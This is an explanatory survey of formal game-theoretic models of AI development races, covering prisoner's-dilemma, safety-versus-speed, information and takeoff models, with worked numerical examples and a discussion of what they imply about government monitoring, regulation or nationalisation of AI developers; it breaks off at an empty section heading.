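# Formal models of AI development races and what they predict about state control

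## What a race model is and what counts as state control

A race model of AI development is a mathematical game in which two or more competitors, which may be companies or countries, gain from reaching an AI milestone first and choose how fast or how safely to proceed. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of those tasks. Researchers have built these models since at least 2013, mostly to study when competition leads developers to take risks.

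The idea that AI development is a race also implies two larger forecasts. One is that governments will take over AI development because it is too important to leave to private companies. The other is that a single company or country will end up on top, because races have winners. The two main questions in this subject are whether each of these outcomes is likely if AI development is a race.

People were arguing about state control of AI in late 2026. Private companies were building the most capable systems, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes as a departure from earlier technologies, in which states were more involved. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. *The United States Must Reject Government Control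 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, treats such calls as a reaction that every major technological revolution provokes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three possible futures to his staff that autumn, according to a report in The Information relayed by Inc. Russia. In one, an international agency inspects AI developers much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In another, the big laboratories merge, or work under one roof, and supply models to member countries. In the third, which he reportedly mentioned for completeness, a single developer gains so much economic power from its self-improving AI that it stops sharing computing capacity with anyone else. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found no new laws in place at the start of December, although several heads of AI companies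 were by then asking for legal limits on themselves.

### The simplest race

The simplest useful model of a race has two players, each with two possible moves. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some risk mitigation. The country that gets AGI first earns a large payoff, and the other earns a smaller one because it can still adopt the technology later. The countries are equally likely to win if they choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

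The RAND game uses letters for these quantities, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. In this example, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, a country that accelerates alone wins three times in four, and the shared cost is 10 for each country. If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of winning and expects half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. A country that accelerates alone expects three quarters of 100 plus a quarter of 20, minus the cost of 10, which is 70. Its slower rival expects 25 plus 15 minus 10, which is 30. If both accelerate, the odds are even again and each expects 60 minus the cost, which is 50. The table lists Country 1's payoff first.

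| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gets 70 by accelerating instead of 60. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating instead of 30. Accelerating is therefore a dominant strategy for Country 1, meaning that it does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both kept to the baseline. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

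This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story, in which two suspects under separate interrogation can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, but if both talk, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, which from highest to lowest are defecting against a cooperator (70 in the table), mutual cooperation (60), mutual defection (50) and cooperating with a defector (30).

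An equilibrium is weaker than a forecast. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is a stable outcome, and the theory doesn't predict which one the friends will reach.

The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. Before the shared loss is subtracted, a country gains 20 by accelerating while its rival does not, so the dilemma holds only while that loss is below 20. If the loss is 30, a lone accelerator gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get from restraint, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium as well (the section on games between states covers races of this kind). Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the loss, because the RAND game imposes the whole loss as soon as one country accelerates. Once a rival has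 accelerated, joining in therefore adds no danger in the model and evens the odds. In reality, a second reckless project might add danger.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that countries guide the choices of their firms and that exactly one country develops AGI. These are fair simplifications for a study of incentives between countries. But because the game assumes both, it is not evidence that states will take charge or that there will be only one winner.

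*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a similar race between two companies, using a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Each firm chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe earns more in each round, whatever the other firm does. At the end, however, a firm may lose all its earnings, including the prize, with a probability that depends on how often it chose Unsafe. Unsafe can therefore be the dominant choice in each round and still be a poor strategy for the whole race. The risk falls on the firm that chose Unsafe, whereas in the RAND game it falls on everybody.

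### Takeoff, and what it means to win

The one-shot game does not model acceleration, although many predictions about governments and AI assume that AI progress will speed up over time.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human researchers. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Its speed depends heavily on the returns to research, or how much AI software improves each time the total research effort behind it doubles. When returns are high, AI systems produce better AI researchers fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, so progress keeps accelerating. When returns are low, the acceleration fades. The section on whether a lead grows gives the formula.

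If a follower trails the leader by six months, its product may be slightly worse in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the same gap could separate a useful research assistant from a system that outclasses every human researcher. A fast takeoff gives governments a stronger reason to step in and less time to do it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, and a unipolar outcome is a lasting state of affairs in which one actor holds such an advantage. Finishing first guarantees neither. In the table above, the country in second place still receives 20 because it can adopt what the winner built. Roussel and colleagues vary the "winner's advantage" from 0, where coming first brings no advantage over the rival, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes the upper extreme, in which the first superintelligence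 can defeat any later one or prevent it from arising. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise starts from the premise that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, and argues from this that racing for it is self-defeating. All of these works assume the size of the winner's prize rather than deriving it from the game.

### Four things "state control" can mean

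"Government control of AI" can mean quite different arrangements, and much of the disagreement about whether it is coming arises because people have different ones in mind.

A government can monitor what a developer does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, who watch the operators without running the plant. The equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to report large training runs and incidents, or stationing government staff in their laboratories.

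A government can control an activity by permitting or blocking it. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine in the United States, though it decides which medicines to work on. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes this kind of government power over the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Ya Libnan reports that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that government should also be able to block training.

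A government can direct the work of firms that remain private. During the Korean War the US government used the Defense Production Act to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and in the coronavirus pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. The AI equivalent would be an order to a laboratory to put a military project ahead of its paying customers. These examples come from a commentary by LawAI, which cautions that the Act's broader powers are largely untested and that governments have barely used the power to allocate goods since the Korean War.

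A government can also own an industry. In 1947, Britain bought out the private owners of its coal mines and put the mines under a public board.

The line between owning a company and directing it is less clear than the coal mines suggest. In 2008 the US government took command of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but private shareholders kept their shares. More recently it bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel without putting officials in charge of the factories. Command matters more than ownership in deciding who steers AI, so nationalisation is best defined as a government acquiring ownership or direct command of a developer. A state-led project, in which a government directs a programme to build advanced AI with or without private contractors, is separate, because a government could start one and leave the existing companies alone.

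Staged control stops short of nationalisation. A government gains influence over private developers step by step, through reporting, permission, procurement and compulsion. The forum essay *Soft Nationalization* uses its title as the name for this process and contrasts it with "total nationalization", meaning full ownership and control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* orders the stages for the United States as visibility, then conditional permission, then operational integration with defence and intelligence work, with seizure a serious option only if those disappoint or a crisis strikes. This order is plausible but not inevitable, because the US government could use the Defense Production Act to try to direct a laboratory before setting up a licensing system.

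### When a conditional prediction can be tested

Predictions about state control are often conditional, such as "if takeoff is fast, states will intervene". Only a fast takeoff without intervention would refute this prediction. A slow takeoff would not refute it, whether or not governments intervened, because the prediction covers only fast takeoffs. A fast takeoff with intervention would support it, but only weakly if the governments would have intervened anyway.

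Testing the prediction therefore requires knowing whether takeoff was fast enough to meet its condition, which is hard to establish. The Cairo Review expects no single moment comparable to the first atomic test, and acknowledges that a takeoff driven by AI improving itself has no clear definition. Without an agreed measure, a forecaster whose prediction failed can reply that takeoff was not fast enough to count. The prediction is easier to test if restated as a matter of degree, so that governments take more control the more AI research accelerates. Even a slow takeoff then provides evidence, if someone measures the acceleration and it varies enough between years or countries to compare.

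The word "intervene" also needs a precise definition. *Soft Nationalization* expects the US government to meet its security concerns in nearly all scenarios by combining policy levers, and to nationalise outright only as a last resort. These levers range from reporting requirements to a ban on research above certain thresholds. The list is useful, but it covers almost anything the government might do, so the prediction is very hard to disprove. A forecast that named one of the four kinds of control and a date would be easier to test.

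Formal race models are of limited help in forecasting state control because they mostly concern safety and speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes developing AGI without regard for safety as "faster and easier". In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), development teams choose a level of safety, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed between a pause and a full race. Neither model includes a government as a player. Drawing conclusions about state control from these models requires adding a government with its own motives and powers, and defending that step separately.

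## Models in which competitors trade safety for speed

In the RAND game, each country chooses between only two speeds, so the game shows that both will accelerate but not how much danger they will accept. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues treated safety as a matter of degree, which let them calculate the probability of a disaster. Two later groups kept the trade-off between safety and speed, but one added luck and the other spread the race over many rounds.

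### Racing to the precipice

In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so going from complete safety to no precautions adds one point to its score.

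Only the winner builds an AI. If its safety level is 0.4, the AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

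The teams' choices depend on what they know. The easiest case to work out is public information, in which every team knows every team's capability. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 0.5, with the leader's capability 0.2 higher than the follower's.

To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8. It overtakes because staying behind would give it only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking.

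The follower has nothing to gain by overtaking when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To overtake, it would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Staying behind also gives it 0.2, because the leader succeeds 40% of the time and the follower values that success half as much as its own. The leader therefore wins, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

The same reasoning works for any lead. Overtaking gives the follower the leader's safety minus the lead. Staying behind gives it the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. The two are equal when:

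leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

Armstrong and colleagues also give this formula, capped at 1. In the example, a lead of 0.5 makes the race completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

The paper also covers two cases in which teams know less. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'; under no information, it knows neither. The paper argues that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

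In these cases, a team has to act on the odds. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Since dropping all precautions is worth one point, µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. For n teams with enmity e, the equilibrium safety levels, again with a maximum of 1, are:

- private information: own capability ÷ (1 + e(n − 1))
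- no information: µ ÷ (e × n)

Under private information, strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take risks with safety to improve their chances. Under no information, all teams choose the same safety level. Each weighs the slightly better chance of winning from cutting safety against the extra danger if it would have won anyway.

For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

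| Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls as skill becomes more important, and ignorance is safest in every row. But public information is safer than private information in the first two rows, so the table doesn't support the abstract's broader claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The body of the paper qualifies that claim for races in which both µ and enmity are low.

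### When more teams make a race more dangerous

Under public information, extra teams always add risk, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 67%.

Extra teams can also add risk under no information. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one rival, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In the same example, the risk rises from 0% to 60%.

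The private-information case is different because only weak teams take risks. Going from two teams to five still raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when µ is 5. When skill matters this much, a disaster requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. Each additional team makes that less likely.

Armstrong and colleagues think splitting up large projects would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember each other's capabilities.

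### Two effects of revealing capabilities

Suppose that µ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and the stronger of two teams has a capability of 0.9. Under private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If both teams publish their capabilities, the risk depends on the stronger team's lead. It rises to 90% if the rival has a capability of 0.85, because the lead is only 0.05, and falls to zero if the rival has 0.3, because the lead is then larger than the enmity.

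Revealing capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The overall effect depends on how common close races are. Doubling µ roughly halves the chance that two teams are within a given distance of each other, but cuts the chance that both are below a given capability to a quarter. So the danger under private information shrinks faster as skill becomes more important, which is why private information is safer in the bottom row of the table.

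In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs for two competitors, which they call states, but make the outcome partly a matter of luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

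Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the two-team version of *Racing to the precipice*.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the outcome depends less on luck. When luck decides almost everything, a state gains almost nothing by cutting safety, so it has little reason to. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk increases with decisiveness under no information and private information, except where risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one governed by luck. In their simulations of the public-information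 case, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then declines slightly once the decisiveness parameter, m, exceeds about 20.

Luck also affects whether public or private information is safer. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. When two states know they are nearly level, a small cut in safety could decide the race. A bit more luck makes that cut much less valuable, so both states quickly become more careful. When neither state knows the other's capability, the expected gap is wider, so a bit more luck hardly changes either state's chances, and their behaviour changes slowly.

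With the same values of µ and enmity, the formulas in the older model, *Racing to the precipice*, give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information. A perfectly decisive model therefore suggests that publishing capabilities makes no difference to risk on average, whereas in a race with a lot of luck it lowers the risk. In both models, the risk with no information is never higher than with private information.

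Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness in the early, uncertain stages of research and secrecy near the end. To follow this advice, a government would have to know how decisive the race is, which they concede is hard to quantify. They infer it from how confident scientists and officials sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping secrets. This fits the model, but the Second World War would explain the secrecy just as well.

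They also match four historical cases to the model's combinations of private or public information and a small or large gap between competitors. For example, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't provoke a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States, which was close behind, gave new priority to its delayed satellite project. States that openly trail the nuclear powers have mostly accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

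The fourth case, the missile race of the 1950s, fits the model less well. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as private information because the Soviet Union never proved its claims. But the Air Force thought it knew the United States was far behind, and in the model a state that knows this competes less. There is only one case for each combination, so the examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

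Other models also cast doubt on the idea that a large lead is safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide whether to deploy a technology before learning to make it less risky. If enmity between the rivals is only moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in this line of research, a bigger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

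### Races that last many rounds

In the models so far, each team makes a single decision about safety, but real developers release products, watch their competitors and change course. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore models a race as a series of rounds, each bringing the players closer to "AI supremacy" in some field.

In every round, two developers share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost that an unsafe one avoids, and the unsafe one moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. As in the two-company race described earlier, only an unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which it ignored safety.

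A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or reciprocate, which means starting safe and then copying what its rival did in the previous round.

The outcome depends on how long the race is. In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 per round, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market hardly matters. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers care more about their income from the market.

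In the short race, two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones do, but they get it 1.5 times as fast. So they do better than a safe pair unless the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

But a developer may also face a rival of the other type. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both types are equally common, unsafe developers win three times as much on average, and win it 1.5 times as fast. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

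When the probability of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the developers end up unsafe, even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. Reciprocity doesn't help, because a developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and can't recover the prize by copying its rival afterwards. Adding competitors widens the range, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. With five developers, the range is 33% to 94%.

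In a long race, an unsafe developer gains mainly by avoiding the cost of safety, although it also takes a somewhat larger share of the market from a safe rival. A reciprocating developer is at a disadvantage for one round and then matches its rival, while two reciprocating developers both stay safe, so reciprocity is much more robust than unconditional safety. If nobody monitors the developers, reciprocity spreads when the probability of a setback is above 25%, but unconditional safety spreads only when it is above 64%.

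In the long race, developers earn more as a group by being unsafe whenever the probability of a setback is below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, they are therefore safer than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should promote risk-taking in that range.

That advice deserves scepticism for two reasons. First, the model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. This excludes harm to the public, so the model can't show that risk-taking is good for society. Second, in the payoff table, a reciprocating developer can copy an unsafe rival for almost the whole race without any risk of a setback, although the paper's rule ties that risk to the share of unsafe rounds. If the rule applied to reciprocating developers too, the threshold for reciprocity in this example would rise from 25% to 50%, and the range in which developers are "too safe" would disappear.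 That range also disappears in the paper's supplementary analysis when a setback hits both competitors equally.

### What imitation assumes

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who copy one another rather than calculate their best move. Players occasionally compare their payoff with someone else's, and the more that player earned relative to them, the more likely they are to copy that player's strategy. In the paper's main setting, a player has about a 73% chance of copying someone who earned 10 more. Players also try a new strategy at random from time to time.

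Assuming players imitate one another is attractive because they don't have to understand the game or predict what rivals will do. But unlike rational choice, imitation requires many similar races, information about how other players did, and time for players to change their behaviour before it matters.

The two approaches can also give different answers. Suppose the finish line is near and the probability of a setback is 90%. If everyone else is unsafe, a rational developer stays unsafe too, because a 10% chance of keeping its share of the prize is better than no share. It is therefore an equilibrium for every developer to be unsafe. But if developers instead imitate those who earn more, the population moves towards safety, because pairs of safe developers earn far more than pairs of unsafe ones.

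Imitation is a reasonable model of how companies behave when they release one product after another. It is harder to apply to a race for superintelligence that may happen only once, since there would be no earlier winners to copy. The section on experiments describes how people play a version of this game.

### Races between unequal competitors

The population in that model is fully mixed, so any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers on a network in which each competes with and copies only its neighbours. It leaves out the reciprocating strategy.

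Limiting who meets whom makes little difference on its own. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as in the mixed population. But in a short race on a network where most developers have few connections and a few "hubs" have many, there is much less unsafe behaviour in the range where safety would benefit everyone, though it doesn't disappear.

Hubs matter because each developer's payoff is the total from all its races. A hub can earn a lot simply by competing in many markets, and its neighbours then copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each payoff by the number of neighbours, the benefit of inequality almost vanished. The result depends on whether companies imitate the rival with the highest total profit or the highest profit per market, and the model doesn't show which is more realistic.

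In the same study, making a few developers always act safely, whatever they lost by it, reduced unsafe behaviour across the network when the biggest hubs were chosen first. In long races among 1,000 developers, committing only the largest hub to safety was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

This suggests that regulating a few central companies could be enough, but it's not clear that this applies to the most advanced AI. If a handful of leading developers all compete with each other, their network looks more like the fully mixed population, where inequality in connections can't help.

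### What the models take for granted

Each result depends on assumptions about the prize, the winner and the victims of a disaster. The table lists one important assumption for each model.

| Model | Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score always wins | The leader's safety no longer equals its lead divided by enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, basic version | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Risk is higher, because the loser's carelessness also counts |
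| Han and colleagues | A setback hits only the unsafe developer | In long races, developers are no longer "too safe" |

*Racing to the precipice* also assumes that losers are harmless. In the earlier example of two teams with an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 is completely safe, so the risk in the model is zero. The follower's equilibrium safety level is only 0.5, but this adds no risk because the follower never gets to build its AI. If it built one anyway, a comfortable lead would no longer guarantee safety.

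Emery-Xu and colleagues explore this by letting the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. States then become less careful, because each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival. In their example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, with no information and with luck removed, both states choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions count, but 0.44 if both states' count equally. The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

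The prize is fixed in all three models, but they treat second place differently. In the short version of the race with many rounds, a developer that finishes second gets none of the prize. If it received a share, safe behaviour would spread at lower setback probabilities. In the other two models, low enmity has a similar effect, since a team that expects to benefit from its rival's AI has less reason to gamble. Enmity can't exceed 1 in either model, which rules out competitors who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

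None of the models lets competitors leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most countries have never started a nuclear weapons programme, and that in a model with a cost of entry, some states might do best by staying out. They also assume that both states know how decisive the race is. If a state wrongly believes that its rival sees the race as decisive, it may cut safety in response to a threat that doesn't exist.

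### What this means for governments

*Racing to the precipice* is about "teams", *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* is about "states", and *To regulate or not* applies its model to both companies and countries. The first two use the same payoffs. Relabeling a "team" as a "state" changes no equation, so a result about risk in these models applies equally to two private laboratories and two national projects.

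These models come closest to describing a government in an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues on regime type. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. But the extension adds only one number, for how bad each competitor considers a disaster, and the values used for a democracy and an autocracy could also describe a cautious company and a reckless one.

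Han and colleagues include a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer may be caught in any round and lose its market income for that round. The probability of being caught is a parameter of the model, and the regulator has no goals and makes no choices. When the finish line is near, this regulation has almost no effect, because a developer that is caught can still win the prize. To change behaviour at that point, a government would have to threaten the prize itself, for example by disqualifying the developer.

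These models can estimate how a government takeover would affect safety, but only given assumptions about what the takeover would change. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, since fewer teams usually means less risk. If µ is 1, capabilities are public and five companies compete with an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67%. If governments merge the companies into two national projects and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 42%. But if the two countries are bitter rivals and enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 67%.

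The formulas don't predict whether governments would merge the companies, or how hostile the resulting projects would be. A later section covers work that addresses these questions more directly by adding market structure and a public developer.

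## Models that follow the race through takeoff

The danger of AI would change during a takeoff as AI systems became more capable each month and developers learned more about controlling them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) includes both changes in a model of a race between AI companies and asks how much faster the companies go than they would under a shared speed limit.

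### One lab's takeoff

A lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses a share for capability research, which stays fixed throughout the takeoff, and uses the rest to serve customers.

In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the lab chooses. Quadrupling the compute spent on research doubles the pace of progress. AI also helps with the research, so the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning.

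A lab that spends half its compute on capability research finishes in 18 months. If it spends a quarter instead, it finishes only about four months later, because it has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model it comes from using a dangerous model, which adds risk every month, and from training a more capable one, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

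The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Slowing down therefore lets the lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also makes the lab spend more months at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. If V is 8%, a month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.08. If safety research taught the labs nothing, V would be negative, because delay would only prolong the danger.

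### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Suppose three labs each produce a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, each keeps its existing business and one wins a commercial prize.

Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs arrived together.

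In the main example, the prize is worth three times as much as one lab's existing business. If each business is worth 1, a lab with an even chance expects 1 from its business and 1 from the prize, or 2 in total.

If one lab delays by a month while its rivals don't, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5%. Receiving the income a month later lowers the payoff by another 0.25%, because the model discounts future income by 3% a year. In total, the delay reduces the lab's expected payoff by 2.75%.

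In return, the lab is more likely to survive and collect. But only one of the three labs has slowed down, so the industry's hazard falls by only a third of V. The delay is worthwhile for the lab if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

For N labs, the same comparison is:

V ÷ N = r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N

Here r is the monthly discount rate, not the returns to research, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which is 3 out of 6 in the example. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition in the paper:

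V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, Nr is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month, and labs keep racing as long as another month of delay is worth less than that.

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning falls, and the hazard falls by all of V instead of a third of it. The labs as a group therefore gain from another month of delay whenever V is above r, which is only 0.25%.

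### What the model finds

The table shows the main results. In the row without a contest, the winner of the prize does not depend on who arrives first.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
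| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chooses the value of κ that produces this split. The row for three racing labs therefore describes the starting assumptions, and the other rows are results that depend on them.

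The common rule is close to a pause. A lab can finish with 0.06% of its compute only because compute keeps doubling, so that after 69 months this share is more than the lab's entire compute at the start. It's not clear that investors would keep paying for this growth if capability had almost stopped improving. The labs are also very patient because their discount rate is low, and companies that discounted the future more heavily would choose a shorter delay.

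Adding labs makes each of them race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller part of the total danger. The condition for accepting another month rises from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four. In the table, however, extra labs don't add danger by themselves, because the model divides a fixed hazard among them. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may spend less on research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

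Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from labs ignoring the harm they might do to each other. Removing only the contest cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If the contest remains but each lab counts all of the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger puts three times as much relative weight on its gain from speed. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but 39% if it is removed second.

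The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the corresponding shares are 69% and 20%.

### Where the fit fails

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs choose to use half their compute for research. A short takeoff spreads the same 75% risk over fewer months, so staying an extra month at a dangerous level causes a larger loss. At a research share of 50%, this loss is 6.4% a month in a nine-month takeoff and 2.6% in an 18-month takeoff. The benefit of extra safety knowledge is about 11% a month in both.

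In the nine-month case, a lab whose rivals spend half their compute on research does better by almost stopping or by racing at full speed than by matching them. This case is plausible, since Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stage run from 9 to 18 months.

The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Below that level, the danger is so low that labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest for the prize. Someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff carries a 5% or 10% risk can't use this version of the model to blame the contest for the speed of the race.

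Labs can still race when the fit fails. If κ stays at 0.075, they spend 95% of their compute on research in both a nine-month and a 12-month takeoff.

### Will the White House accord slow development?

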